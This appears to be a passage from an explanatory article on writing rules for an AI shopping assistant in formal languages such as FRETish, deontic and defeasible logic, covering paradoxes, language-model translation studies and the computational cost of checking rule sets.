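A condition can start with "upon" or "whenever". "Upon" brings the requirement into force at the moment the condition becomes true, while "whenever" applies it at every moment the condition is true. "If" and "when" are synonyms of "upon", a detail that could easily be overlooked by people who use "if" and "whenever" interchangeably.

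There are ten timing options: immediately, next, always, never, eventually, until, before, for, within and after. If the author leaves the field empty, FRET assumes "eventually". This default is dangerous for the refund rule. Someone who translates the ACE conditional word for word might write:

> if refund_paid Assistant shall satisfy manager_approved

In FRETish, this requires a manager to approve at the time of the payment or later. If an approval is recorded only at the moment it is given, the formula accepts refunds approved a week late and rejects refunds approved in advance, which is the reverse of what the shop wants.

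The probability field matters for AI components, which rarely get everything right. Mavridou and colleagues placed it just before the timing, so that it applies only to the response. Suppose one customer in a thousand asks for a refund, and the shop wants a 99% chance that the assistant answers such a request within a minute. If the probability covered the whole requirement, an assistant that ignored every refund request would still satisfy it, because 99.9% of customers don't ask for a refund.

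### From the refund rule to a formula

Each combination of options has its own formula pattern, and FRET now has 560 of them. It builds each pattern from smaller pieces. Suppose that the shop wants a separate approval for each request:

> upon refund_requested Assistant shall before refund_paid satisfy manager_approved

Shortening the names to "requested", "paid" and "approved", the translation goes as follows:

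1. The timing is "before", so FRET produces "approved releases ¬paid". The ban on payment stays in force until a manager approves, and still applies at the moment of the approval, so the approval has to come strictly first.
2. The probability field is empty, so the response is mandatory in every case.
3. The condition starts with "upon", so FRET applies the ban each time "requested" changes from false to true. It adds a second part in case "requested" is already true when the run begins.
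4. The scope is empty, so the requirement applies throughout the run. A scope such as "in sale mode" would confine the formula to the periods when the sale is on.

The result is:

> always ((¬requested ∧ next requested) → next (approved releases ¬paid)) ∧ (requested → (approved releases ¬paid))

The formula leaves out the component, and "shall" adds no obligation operator. As in plain first-order logic, breaking the requirement just makes the formula false.

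Three of the readings of "has approved" discussed earlier now have different FRETish sentences:

| Reading | FRETish |
|---|---|
| One approval covers all later refunds on the order. | Assistant shall before refund_paid satisfy manager_approved |
| Each request needs its own approval. | upon refund_requested Assistant shall before refund_paid satisfy manager_approved |
| The approval must still stand when the assistant pays. | whenever refund_paid Assistant shall immediately satisfy approval_stands |

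The last sentence relies on the order system to make "approval_stands" true when a manager approves and false when the manager withdraws the approval.

FRETish has no quantifiers, so all of these sentences are about one order. The shop's software would have to create a copy of the rule for each order. Like the earlier property ApprovedByManager(o), "manager_approved" leaves out which manager approved the order.

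### Diagrams and simulation

FRET shows the author of each requirement what it means, in words and with a timeline diagram. *Why just FRET when you can Refactor?* (Luckcuck, Farrell and Sheridan, 2022) describes the diagram's labels: M marks the scope, TC the triggering condition and SC the stopping condition. For the per-request rule, TC is the customer's request and SC is the payment, so an author who had written "after" instead of "before" would have a good chance of noticing the mistake.

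FRET also has a simulator, which evaluates the formula on a run of events. A careful author would try at least three runs. The formula correctly accepts a run in which a manager approves a request and the assistant then pays it, and correctly rejects one in which the assistant pays first. It also accepts a run in which a manager approves one request and the assistant pays it twice, because the approval has already lifted the ban. This gap isn't obvious from either the English sentence or the FRETish one, and the shop would need another requirement to prevent double payments.

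An engineer at an aviation company who used FRET with Mavridou and colleagues found the simulator and the descriptions very helpful for such subtleties, but thought that conditions and modes require a deeper understanding of the semantics than a novice's intuition provides. Although the company's staff already knew formal logic, confirming that 21 formulas had the intended meaning took about 30 hours of discussion over several months.

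FRET's developers also have to check that the patterns are correct. Mavridou and colleagues generated random models of systems, independently computed the correct answer for each pattern, and compared it with the formula's result. The tests exposed a mistake in how they had handled scopes. A requirement limited to a mode would have imposed nothing if that mode never ended. The faulty formula looked almost the same as the correct one, and they concluded that nobody should rely on manual effort alone for such formulas. Their tests cover all 560 patterns but not every possible run.

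Once the author is satisfied with the formula, other programs can turn it into a monitor. *Monitoring ROS2* (Perez, Mavridou and colleagues, 2022) connected FRET to tools that convert its past-time formulas into C code for robots. The monitors report violations but do not block the action, so a shop that wanted to stop unapproved refunds would have to add a step that blocks them.

### Results from case studies

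Most published experience with FRETish comes from aircraft and robots. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2025) review four projects in *Adventures in FRET and Specification*. They wrote all the requirements of three systems in FRETish: 42 for an aircraft engine controller, 28 for an inspection rover and 20 for a robot arm that grasps spent rocket stages. For a lung ventilator, they managed 121 of 142. The engine controller began with 14 English requirements, and the rest came from test cases and discussions with the manufacturer.

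Farrell and colleagues wanted quantifiers in two of the projects but did not have them. For the engine controller they used a naming convention to stand for "all sensors", and for the rover they added quantifiers by hand after the translation. They also found it awkward to describe changes between modes, because the response cannot refer to a mode in the scope field. In the robot-arm project, monitors built from the requirements revealed bugs in the requirements.

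Etumi, Taylor and Farrell (2025), in *Towards A Catalogue of Requirement Patterns for Space Robotic Missions*, collected 116 requirements from publications about space robots and wrote them in FRETish. Of these, 41 matched patterns that other researchers had already catalogued for robots, 53 were variants of known or new patterns, 18 matched five new patterns, and four fitted none of them clearly. The work shows that FRETish can express requirements like these. However, the English often omitted timing, which Etumi and colleagues mostly inferred from their understanding of each mission, so the people who ran the missions might not agree with the resulting formulas.

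Choosing between "upon" and "whenever" forced Etumi and colleagues to be more precise. They first used "whenever" in a pattern for moving from one mission phase to the next, then corrected it to "upon" after discussing it with experts. Another of their patterns keeps a robot out of a zone while it is moving. This is less strict than an older pattern, under which a robot that has moved must never be in the zone from then on, because "always" in standard LTL includes the present moment. Etumi and colleagues mistakenly describe their pattern as the stricter one. The five experts they interviewed wanted real-time limits, such as allowing a robot to stay briefly in a forbidden zone, and quantifiers for teams of robots.

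The most recent study is closest to the refund rule. Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, translated 146 requirements for a robot that helps people to get dressed. All 146 could be represented, by 117 different FRETish requirements, since some requirements split into several and others turned out to be the same. One has exactly the form of the simplest refund rule:

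> Robot shall before dressing_complete satisfy correct_dressing_performed

Such requirements are common for the dressing robot but absent from the four earlier projects:

| Timing | Four earlier systems (Farrell and colleagues) | Dressing robot (Chakraborty and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| eventually, or left empty | 66 | 7 |
| always | 50 | 15 |
| next | 50 | 0 |
| until | 34 | 0 |
| immediately | 1 | 45 |
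| before | 0 | 38 |
| within | 0 | 10 |
| other | 10 | 2 |
| Total | 211 | 117 |

The tool may explain part of the difference, since older versions of FRET may have lacked some options. But a robot that works with a person often has to check or confirm something before it proceeds, as does an assistant that needs a manager's approval. The 66 requirements in the top row would be a problem for a monitor, because the response could always come later and so no finite run can violate "eventually".

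The translation also exposed vague terms. "Timely" became 30 seconds in some requirements and five time steps in another, and "a high level of accuracy" became a probability of at least 0.9. FRET cannot supply such numbers, so they came from an expert who had run dressing experiments and who spent about ten hours over ten weeks clarifying the requirements. Checking whether any robot could meet all the requirements also revealed conflicts. Under one requirement, the robot had to confirm a command immediately in a risky situation, but under two others it first had to use more than one means of communication.

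Translating the requirements into FRETish lost some of their meaning. One requirement was that the robot listen for speech while giving audio feedback, and another was that it stop the feedback when the user speaks. Both became the same FRETish sentence, about stopping the feedback. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore kept the links to the original requirements, and they warn that a valid FRETish requirement is not necessarily correct.

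In the largest test of what FRETish can express, Mavridou and colleagues tried 391 requirements, most of them probabilistic, and could write 334 (85%). Many of the others needed time intervals that do not start at zero. A shop's requirement that "the refund must arrive between two and 14 days after approval" would have the same problem. The 85% overstates FRETish's coverage because the sample excluded requirements that FRET's target logic could not express.

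### How typical these languages are

EARS and FRETish are unusual in how much use and testing they have had. Darif and colleagues sort the 133 studies in their review into four types of technique:

- *Standalone templates* are complete sentences with blanks. The review includes EARS and FRET here.
- *Requirement patterns* add guidance to a template, such as when to use it and how to test the result.
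- *Elementary templates* cover part of a requirement, such as "it is never the case that … holds", and authors combine them.
- *Linguistic rules* fix only the order of the parts of speech.

Darif and colleagues judge requirement patterns the most efficient, but this is their assessment of the designs rather than the result of an experiment.

The review found that 51% of the studies introduced a tool, although its summary says that most approaches lack one. Most of these tools are editors, and only two convert ordinary English into a controlled language. There is less evidence that the approaches work. A quarter of the studies report no validation, 35% offer only examples, 16% include an academic case study, and 24% include an industrial one. Only 21 studies report use in industry, often by the company that helped to develop the approach. In 83% of the studies, an author may fill the blanks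 with any terms, so "the purchase" could replace "the order", as in ACE.

The review covers only peer-reviewed publications up to May 2024. It therefore leaves out commercial tools, the probabilistic version of FRETish and most work on using language models to write temporal logic.

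## Obligations, violations and exceptions in deontic logic

FRETish formulas contain no obligation operator. A shop may want to state what the assistant must do after a breach and which refunds are exempt from the rule. Deontic logic has the vocabulary for both, but standard deontic logic does not handle them well.

### Standard deontic logic

As before, Op is true if p is true in every ideal situation, that is, every situation in which everyone respects the rules. Permission (Pp) is again ¬O¬p, and prohibition (Fp) is O¬p. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) spells out a consequence: "not obligatory" is equivalent to "permitted not to". An assistant that doesn't have to offer a voucher may leave it out. Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019), in *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, give two axioms:

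> K: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq)
>
> D: ¬(Op ∧ O¬p)

Under axiom K, if p is obligatory and "if p then q" is obligatory, then q is obligatory too. Axiom D rules out conflicting obligations, so p and not-p cannot both be obligatory. D follows from the assumption that there is at least one ideal situation, since p cannot be both true and false there. A further rule makes every logical truth obligatory.

For a single order, let u stand for "the assistant has refunded the order without a manager's approval". The refund rule is then O¬u. This is equivalent to the earlier version that puts O in front of the whole conditional, because "if the assistant refunds the order, a manager has approved it" is false exactly when u is true.

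### Chisholm's paradox

Suppose the shop adds a reporting rule: "If the assistant has refunded an unapproved order, it must report the refund." Philosophers call this a contrary-to-duty obligation, because it applies only after someone has broken another rule. Let t stand for "the assistant reports an unapproved refund of the order". To prevent false alarms, the shop also forbids the assistant to report an unapproved refund that it has not made. Now suppose the assistant refunds an unapproved order.

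> Refund rule: O¬u
>
> No false reports: O(¬u → ¬t)
>
> Reporting rule: u → Ot
>
> Fact: u

In English these four statements are plainly compatible. In standard deontic logic they are not:

1. By axiom K, the ban on false reports gives O¬u → O¬t.
2. Together with the refund rule, this gives O¬t: the assistant must not report.
3. The reporting rule and the fact give Ot: the assistant must report.
4. Axiom D excludes having both.

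The philosopher Roderick Chisholm published the first puzzle of this kind in 1963, about a man who ought to help his neighbours and doesn't. The shop can't avoid the problem by leaving out the ban on false reports. If only a true account counts as a report, then ¬u → ¬t holds by definition, and the logic makes that conditional obligatory even without the ban. If false accounts count too, the remaining statements are consistent but entail O(¬u ∧ t), an obligation not to have made the refund and to report having made it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* calls this result the pragmatic oddity.

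Perhaps the fault lies in where the formulas put O. Each of the two conditional rules can have O in front of the whole conditional or only in front of its "then" part, which gives four combinations. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto (2026), in *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic*, ran all four versions of Chisholm's example through a theorem prover. With the shop's rules in place of the neighbours, the verdicts are:

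| No false reports | Reporting rule | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| O(¬u → ¬t) | u → Ot | The four statements are inconsistent. |
| O(¬u → ¬t) | O(u → t) | The reporting rule follows from the refund rule. |
| ¬u → O¬t | u → Ot | The ban on false reports follows from the fact u. |
| ¬u → O¬t | O(u → t) | Both rules are redundant, for the same reasons. |

O(u → t) is redundant because it already follows from O¬u. No ideal situation contains an unapproved refund, and a conditional with a false "if" part is true. By the same reasoning, O¬u also entails O(u → ¬t), a duty to conceal the refund. A shop that writes its reporting rule as O(u → t) has therefore not specified what should happen after a breach.

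Giving up axiom D removes the inconsistency but doesn't help much. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the assistant still has both to report and not to report, and in any logic of this family a single such conflict makes everything both obligatory and forbidden.

Assigning times to the obligations helps with refunds, because the assistant must not make the refund beforehand and must report it afterwards. But in other rules with the same structure, the two obligations apply at the same time. An example is "The assistant must not store card numbers. If it stores card numbers, it must encrypt them", where both obligations apply for as long as the numbers are stored.

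Standard deontic logic also has trouble with simple instructions, because it treats whatever follows from something obligatory as obligatory too. Since "p" entails "p or q", an assistant that must email a receipt must also email a receipt or publish the customer's address. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Deontic Logic* lists this example, Ross's paradox, among the puzzles about that principle. The paradox doesn't affect a checker that tests only the rules as written, since publishing the address still leaves the receipt unsent. But a planning program could derive the "or" version and then choose whichever action is easier.

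### Conditional obligation

One remedy is to make the condition part of the operator. O(q/p) means "given p, it ought to be that q", and logics with this two-place operator are known as dyadic. In Lennart Åqvist's system E, situations are no longer just ideal or not. Some are better than others, and O(q/p) is true if q is true in all the best situations among those where p is true. Suppose the shop ranks four situations like this:

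| Rank | Unapproved refund | Report of one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | no | no |
| 2 | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no |
| 3 | no | yes |

All three rules now come out true, even if the assistant has made an unapproved refund. The best situation overall contains no unapproved refund, so the refund rule is true. The best situation without an unapproved refund contains no report. The best situation with an unapproved refund, at rank 2, contains a report, so O(t/u) is true. No rule follows from the others or from the fact that the assistant made an unapproved refund.

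The drawback is that facts no longer trigger obligations. From u and O(t/u), system E does not derive that the assistant must report. Worse, if a query about what the assistant must do states no condition, the answer is that it must not report, because the query is then about the best situation overall. The query therefore has to include the breach. Ross's paradox also remains in system E.

José Carmo and Andrew Jones designed another dyadic logic that does derive obligations from facts. It separates ideal obligations from actual ones, which take into account what is already settled. If the assistant has made an unapproved refund and can still report it, it actually ought to report it, though ideally it ought to have made neither the refund nor a report. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "ought" does not seem to have two meanings, and that it is unclear which kind of obligation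 should guide action. The second objection seems manageable for a shop, which could use actual obligations to instruct the assistant and ideal ones to audit it. But the logic needs several extra operators, and somebody has to record what is settled and what is still possible.

### Exceptions and priorities

Suppose the shop decides that refunds under 10 euros need no approval. In the logics described so far, the simplest way to add this is to include the amount in the refund rule's condition. Defeasible deontic logic lets the shop keep the rule unchanged and add an exception. *Stable Normative Explanations* (2023) describes the underlying defeasible logic as a set of facts, a set of rules and a relation that ranks some rules as stronger than others. The conclusion of a defeasible rule normally holds, unless something opposes it.

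Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, formalise an Australian law with the same shape as the refund rule: nobody may engage in a credit activity without a licence. They write it as a general ban and a stronger rule that permits the activity to licence holders. The shop's rules can follow that pattern, with [O] for obligation and [P] for permission:

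> ban: ⇒ [O] ¬refund
>
> approval: approved ⇒ [P] refund
>
> small: under_10_euros ⇒ [P] refund
>
> report: [O] ¬refund, refund ⇒ [O] report

The shop also states that "approval" and "small" are both stronger than "ban". To prove a conclusion, the program must find a rule for it whose conditions are met. For every rule for the opposite conclusion, it must also show either that the rule's conditions are not met or that a stronger rule beats it.

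| Order | What happens |
|---|---|
| 8 euros, not approved | "Small" beats "ban", so the assistant may refund. |
| 80 euros, approved | "Approval" beats "ban", so the assistant may refund. |
| 80 euros, not approved | Nothing beats "ban". If the assistant refunds anyway, "report" obliges it to report. |

Chisholm's paradox does not arise here. The program derives an obligation not to refund, but it does not infer from this that no refund took place, so a ban on false reports is not triggered.

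This version also settles what "unless" means, because approval now gives permission. If the shop also bans refunds on gift cards and a manager approves one, the new ban conflicts with the "approval" rule, and the shop has to say which is stronger. If it doesn't, the program proves neither the ban nor the permission. Governatori and colleagues call an action weakly permitted when nothing proves it forbidden, so an assistant that accepts weak permission would issue the refund. A cautious shop should therefore let the assistant act only on permissions that the program proves from a rule.

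There is also a choice about how to count breaches. Governatori and colleagues have an operator, ⊗, for a duty and its fallback:

> ⇒ [O] ¬refund ⊗ report

Under this single rule, an assistant that makes an unapproved refund and then reports it has still complied, though less well than if it had not made the refund. Under the separate "ban" and "report" rules above, it has broken the ban and obeyed the reporting rule. The ⊗ form suits contracts in which a late payer who then pays interest is back in good standing. Most shops would probably prefer the separate rules, since under the single rule an assistant could make any number of unapproved refunds and stay compliant by reporting each one.

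Computing the conclusions in this logic takes time proportional to the size of the rule set, but this speed requires a less expressive language. Conclusions cannot contain "or", which avoids Ross's paradox, and one deontic operator cannot stand inside another. Verdicts can also change as facts are added. For example, the program may permit a refund, then forbid it when the record shows that the customer paid by gift card. The priorities must be supplied by someone who knows which rule is meant to prevail when two conflict.

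### Comparing logics with LogiKEy

LogiKEy, the framework that Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre set out, leaves the choice of logic open. It defines deontic logics inside higher-order logic, which can quantify over predicates as well as things. A deontic formula becomes a predicate of situations, and the obligation operator of standard deontic logic is one line:

> Op := λw. ∀v (R(w, v) → p(v))

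The λ marks a function of the situation w, and R(w, v) means that v is ideal from the standpoint of w. Defining System E takes about 30 lines. An existing proof assistant, Isabelle/HOL, can then search for proofs and counterexamples in any logic the user has defined, so the user can try another logic by changing the definitions, without needing another prover.

The framework's developers tested this on a case from European data protection law. A company must process personal data lawfully, must erase data it has processed unlawfully, and has agreed to keep data it has processed lawfully. It then processes some data unlawfully. In standard deontic logic, the prover derived a contradiction within milliseconds, and from that it derived an obligation to kill a person named Mary. In system E, it found a model of the rules and a counterexample to the obligation to kill Mary.

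That shows the rules are consistent in system E, but the published queries omit the question a data officer would ask, whether the company must erase this data now. As with the refund report, the question gets the wrong answer if it is stated without a condition. The rules entail that the company should keep the data, because in the best situations it processed the data lawfully.

Like first-order logic, higher-order logic is undecidable, although the provers still handle many decidable problems efficiently. Somebody on the team also has to know Isabelle. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto report from three years of teaching with it that the tool itself was students' main source of difficulty. LogiKEy also doesn't settle which deontic logic to use, and its developers expect the search for the most suitable one to stay open for quite some time.

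### When plain conditions are enough

Many engineers would ask why an agent's rules need any of this. A monitor in front of the payment tool needs only one condition:

> allow the refund if a manager has approved it or the amount is under 10 euros

The formula has no obligation operator O, and it expresses the exception with an "or". This approach has some theoretical support, since the consistency tests that Solomakhin and colleagues devised for SBVR rules run on ordinary first-order formulas.

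If all of a shop's refunds pass through one gateway, a plain condition without a deontic operator is enough. The monitor checks each refund before it happens and blocks any that break the condition, so there are no violations to reason about. Even if some refunds can bypass the gateway, the reporting rule doesn't need a deontic operator. "Whenever the assistant has made an unapproved refund, it reports it within a minute" can be written as a temporal formula about what the assistant does. A monitor can raise an alarm when the formula is violated, though it cannot make the assistant write the report.

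This works because a monitor checks each formula against the record separately, so a false refund rule doesn't affect the reporting rule. In a theorem prover that takes the rules and the record together as premises, a broken rule can affect the others, because "there are no unapproved refunds" and "here is an unapproved refund" contradict each other. The shop needs deontic logic, or something that does the same job, when a program has to reason from rules that someone has already broken, check whether an explicit permission still holds after a new ban, or find out whether two departments' policies conflict.

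Some recent systems use less than a full deontic logic. Kaewsawee et al. (2026), in *PolicyKG*, translate institutional policies into machine-checkable constraints. They annotate which rules override others so that a later tool can reason with this information. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) writes obligations as constraints in answer set programming, a rule language related to Prolog. It names each constraint so that other rules can determine when it applies, and reports that this resolves the paradoxes.

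### Translation by language models

*From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct evidence on whether language models can write defeasible deontic rules. Models translated 22 passages on complaint handling from an Australian telecommunications code. A version of GPT-4o with extra training on other parts of the code produced one of the best results. It wrote 45 rules, and 36 of them had the same conditions and conclusion as one of the 52 rules written by human experts. It missed about three in ten of the experts' rules.

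In this comparison, every model labelled every obligation, permission and prohibition correctly. The errors were in conditions, vocabulary and omissions. One passage allows a supplier to close a complaint only with the customer's consent or after following certain other clauses. A translation of it contained four permissions to close a complaint but no ban on closing one otherwise. The same omission in the refund rules would keep "approval" and "small" but lose "ban", so no refund would be forbidden.

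The test is small, and the team seems to have refined its instructions to the models on passages from the same sections. On the other hand, the experts' version is only one interpretation. Horner and colleagues cite an experiment in which three experienced coders independently translated parts of a copyright law. Even after they had agreed on a vocabulary, only 26% to 53% of their rules had the same meaning.

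*Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (Farjami, Redondi and Valentino, 2026) used LogiKEy to compare target logics. GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model formalised 103 short arguments, many of them from medical ethics, in first-order logic, standard deontic logic and two dyadic logics. If the prover could not complete an argument, the model revised it, up to three times. GPT-4o with standard deontic logic did best, with 77.67% of arguments proved. First-order logic produced fewer proofs, and the dyadic logics led to more syntax errors.

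These figures do not measure faithful translation, because a proof counts even if the model added the premise that makes it work. In one example about a confused patient who refuses treatment, the premise added under standard deontic logic was that you ought to treat when the reason not to treat no longer counts, which is close to the conclusion. Standard deontic logic scored best but also has Chisholm's paradox, so ease of proof is a poor reason to choose it for rules about breaches.

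*DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) tested rule-following on a larger scale, with 6,232 questions about taxes, baggage fees, housing and immigration. Models could answer directly or translate the rules and the case into Prolog, without deontic operators. The best score on the hardest tax calculations was 44.4%. On hard baggage questions, which are the closest to a shop's policy, OpenAI's o3 scored 90.8% when shown worked examples of Prolog translations and 18.5% without them. Similar examples lowered its score on taxes.

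A follow-up, *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026), let models look up rules as they needed them. This raised the best scores, but weaker models often did worse on calculations while using far more text. *DeonticBench* tested no model newer than GPT-5.2, so newer ones may well score higher. The kind of error matters more to a shop than the exact score. Many of the wrong answers in *DeonticBench* came from Prolog programs that ran normally, and fewer than half were crashes.

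## Expressive power and the cost of automatic checking

The choice of logic also determines what a program can find out about a set of rules and how long that takes. One person can check a dozen rules for conflicts by hand, but checking several hundred rules from different departments requires a program, and in some logics that program is not guaranteed to finish.

### Four questions about a set of rules

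These two rules are not satisfiable, because they cannot both be true:

> Every assistant has a supervisor.
>
> At least one assistant has no supervisor.

Two rules about every order cannot contradict each other in this way, because both are true in a shop with no orders. Conflicts between such rules usually show up as vacuity instead. A rule is vacuous if its condition can never arise:

> No assistant refunds a gift card.
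>
> Every assistant that refunds a gift card informs a manager.

If the first rule is obeyed, the second never applies. A program can detect this by adding "some assistant refunds a gift card" to the rules and testing whether the result is satisfiable. If it isn't, the second rule is vacuous. A vacuous rule often indicates a mistake, but the reporting rule for unapproved refunds is vacuous by design, since it applies only when the refund rule has been broken.

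A rule can also follow from the others:

> Every refund over 100 euros needs a manager's approval.
>
> Every refund over 500 euros needs a manager's approval.

The second rule follows from the first, so if the shop deletes only the second rule to speed up large refunds, nothing will change.

The last question is whether the rules are *realisable*, meaning that some system can obey them whatever its environment does:

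> When a customer requests a refund, the assistant shall refund the order immediately.
>
> The assistant shall not refund an order before a manager has approved it.

These rules are satisfiable, because managers could approve every order before anyone asks for a refund, but they are not realisable, because the assistant controls neither the managers nor the customers. If a customer asks for a refund on an unapproved order, the assistant has to break one of the rules.

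A program can answer the questions about vacuity and entailment by testing satisfiability, so the computation needed for three of the four questions depends on that test. Realisability needs a different method that takes more computation.

### How the cost grows with the grammar

Pratt-Hartmann (2015), in *Semantic Complexity in Natural Language*, measures the cost of testing satisfiability for small fragments of English, each with a fixed grammar and an unlimited supply of nouns and verbs. The measure is how the time or memory grows with the number of sentences in the worst case. From easiest to hardest, the classes are:

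- *NLogSpace* and *PTime*: a program can always answer quickly. NLogSpace problems also need very little working memory.
- *NPTime*, usually called NP: a program can quickly verify a solution that someone hands it, but the known ways of finding one can take exponential time.
- *ExpTime*: the time can grow exponentially, and for the hardest problems in the class no faster method exists.
- *NExpTime*: even verifying a solution can take exponential time.
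- *Undecidable*: no program answers correctly in every case.

Each fragment in the table is among the hardest problems in its class.

| Grammar | Example | Class |
|---|---|---|
| "every", "some" and "no" with nouns | Every refund is a payment. | NLogSpace |
| the same, with relative clauses | Every order that is not a return is a sale. | NPTime |
| the same, with transitive verbs but no relative clauses | Every assistant answers some customer. | NLogSpace |
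| transitive verbs and relative clauses | No assistant refunds an order that no manager approves. | ExpTime |
| the same, with pronouns that refer to the nearest candidate | Every manager who withdraws an approval alerts every assistant that helps him. | NExpTime |
| the same, with pronouns that refer to any candidate | Every manager who withdraws an approval alerts every assistant that uses it. | Undecidable |

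The simplest sentences can be represented as arrows between terms. "Every refund is a payment" is an arrow from "refund" to "payment", and "every payment is a transaction" is an arrow from "payment" to "transaction". Adding "no refund is a transaction" creates a contradiction if any refund exists, and the program finds it by following the arrows from "refund" to "transaction".

Relative clauses make automatic checking harder because they introduce alternatives. "Every order that is not a return is a sale" means that each order is a return or a sale, and the program may have to try both. Thirty such independent choices give about a billion combinations. Pratt-Hartmann shows that the fragment can encode any problem in propositional logic, which is why its complexity is NPTime.

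Transitive verbs by themselves do not make automatic checking harder in this way, although people find them harder to reason about. Pratt-Hartmann gives the example that if some artist admires no beekeeper, and every beekeeper admires some artist, then some artist is not a beekeeper. The argument is valid, but most readers need a moment to see why. He calls the extra difficulty purely psychological. Checking sentences with transitive verbs takes a lot of computation when the grammar also has relative clauses, because each thing that a rule requires to exist can bring its own set of alternatives.

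The fourth example in the table restates the refund rule in a form logically equivalent to the ACE conditional. This form contains no pronoun and no "unless", so it belongs to a decidable fragment.

A designer who wants fast automatic checks has to do more than ban relative clauses. Even without them, adding the prefix "non-", as in "every non-manager emails some non-customer", raises the complexity of the fragment with transitive verbs to ExpTime. Adding number phrases such as "at most three" raises the complexity of the simplest fragment to NPTime and that of the fragment with transitive verbs to NExpTime.

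Verbs with two objects, as in "a manager sends a report to a director", have a smaller effect in fragments without pronouns. They raise the complexity of checking to PTime without relative clauses and to NExpTime with them. But Pratt-Hartmann and Third (2006), in *More Fragments of Language*, found that even pronouns that refer to the nearest candidate make a fragment undecidable if it has both such verbs and relative clauses.

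### Why pronouns have this effect

The last two examples in the table differ only in their final words. In the first, "him" is the manager:

> ∀x ((Manager(x) ∧ ∃y (Approval(y) ∧ Withdraws(x, y))) → ∀y ((Assistant(y) ∧ Helps(y, x)) → Alerts(x, y)))

The formula mentions three things but compares only two at a time. After it has dealt with the approval, it can reuse the variable y for the assistant. In the second example, "it" is the approval:

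> ∀x ∀y ((Manager(x) ∧ Approval(y) ∧ Withdraws(x, y)) → ∀z ((Assistant(z) ∧ Uses(z, y)) → Alerts(x, z)))

The formula now needs three variables, because it must still refer to the approval while relating the assistant to the manager. First-order logic is decidable with two variables but undecidable with three.

Pratt-Hartmann measures nearness along the branches of the sentence's grammatical tree, where the subject, "every manager", is closer to the pronoun than "an approval" is. ACE instead links the pronoun to the most recent noun phrase that fits, here "an approval". ACE's rule can therefore select the reading that makes checking undecidable.

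The proof of undecidability uses three-way comparisons to build a grid. In plainer English than the original, its sentences are:

1. There is at least one cell.
2. Every cell has a cell to its right and a cell above it.
3. Any cell above a cell's right-hand neighbour is diagonal to the original cell.
4. If one cell is above another, it has the other's diagonal neighbour on its right.

Sentences 3 and 4 each relate three cells, and they ensure that going right then up leads to the same cell as going up then right. The cells then behave like an endless grid, whereas without these two sentences they could branch out like a tree. Further sentences can give each cell one of a few colours and restrict which colours may be neighbours. No algorithm can decide, for every set of colours and restrictions, whether a permitted colouring exists, because successive rows can represent successive steps of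 a computer program. A general test for satisfiability would decide this, so no such test can exist.

The result means only that no single method is certain to finish on every set of rules the grammar allows. Shops do not write rules about endless grids, and one rule about withdrawn approvals does not make a rule set impossible to check.

### What each target logic can express

The same trade-off applies to the logics that the controlled languages translate into. The description logic in the table is ALCQI, which Solomakhin and colleagues used for SBVR rules.

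| Logic | What it can express | A requirement it cannot express | Cost of testing satisfiability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propositional | Combinations of fixed facts, such as "order 17 is approved" | The refund rule for every order, including future ones | NPTime |
| Description logic | Classes, relations between pairs of things, and counting | A manager who withdraws an approval alerts every assistant that uses it. | ExpTime |
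| Full first-order | Any number of things, with relations of any size | Every approval goes back to the owner through a chain of delegations of any length. | Undecidable |
| Linear temporal | The order of events, for fixed facts | Whoever approved an order handles complaints about it, however many managers there are. | PSpace |
| First-order modal, with necessity and obligation | What must be so and what ought to be so, for any number of things | The assistant must report a breach within a minute. | Undecidable |

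PSpace contains the problems that a program can solve with a moderate amount of memory, though possibly over a very long time. It lies between NPTime and ExpTime.

An author can avoid some of these limits by treating more things as objects. The ACE version of the refund rule did this with times T and S, which let first-order logic express the order of events. Checking then takes as much computation as the richer logic requires. Restricting the form of rules can also reduce the computation. For example, SBVR rules with a single modal operator at the front need only first-order tests.

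First-order logic cannot express the delegation rule. A formula can describe a chain of two delegations, or of ten, but no single formula covers chains of every finite length. Datalog can express the rule easily by defining direct delegation and then extending it one step at a time.

Adding quantifiers to temporal logic limits what can be checked automatically. The full refund rule, which quantifies over orders and managers, is a formula of first-order temporal logic. A program can eventually find every contradiction in plain first-order logic, but no program can guarantee this in first-order temporal logic. The limit applies only to questions about all possible sequences of events, so it doesn't affect a runtime monitor, which compares the formula with one actual sequence.

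### Realisability of temporal rules

The two rules about immediate refunds look like this in temporal logic:

> always (requested → refund)
>
> always (refund → once approved)

To show that two rules are satisfiable, a program must find one sequence of events in which both are true. To show that they are realisable, it must find a strategy that gives the assistant a correct response to everything customers and managers might do. In the worst case, the time needed to find a strategy grows doubly exponentially with the length of the rules, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially.

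The strategy also cannot depend on the future. Suppose the shop requires the assistant to promise a refund if and only if a manager later approves it. There is a correct set of promises for every sequence of approvals and refusals, so the rule is satisfiable. But no assistant can obey it reliably, because it must choose whether to promise each refund before the manager decides.

One way to repair the original pair is to make the assistant wait until both events have happened:

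> always ((once requested ∧ once approved) → once refund)

Together with the second rule, this is realisable, because the assistant can issue the refund as soon as the order has both a request and an approval.

Someone has to specify which facts the assistant controls, and a mistake in that list can hide a conflict. If the list includes "approved", the original pair passes the test because the assistant can approve each order itself and refund it at the same moment, which is what the shop wrote the rule to prevent.

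Chakraborty and colleagues' study of the dressing robot includes one of the few published realisability checks on requirements of this kind. FRET divides the requirements into connected groups and checks each one with a tool called Kind 2. For the 42 safety requirements, Kind 2 crashed on one group and ran out of time on two. It found four groups unrealisable at the first moment, which Chakraborty and colleagues attribute to missing assumptions about the robot's initial state.

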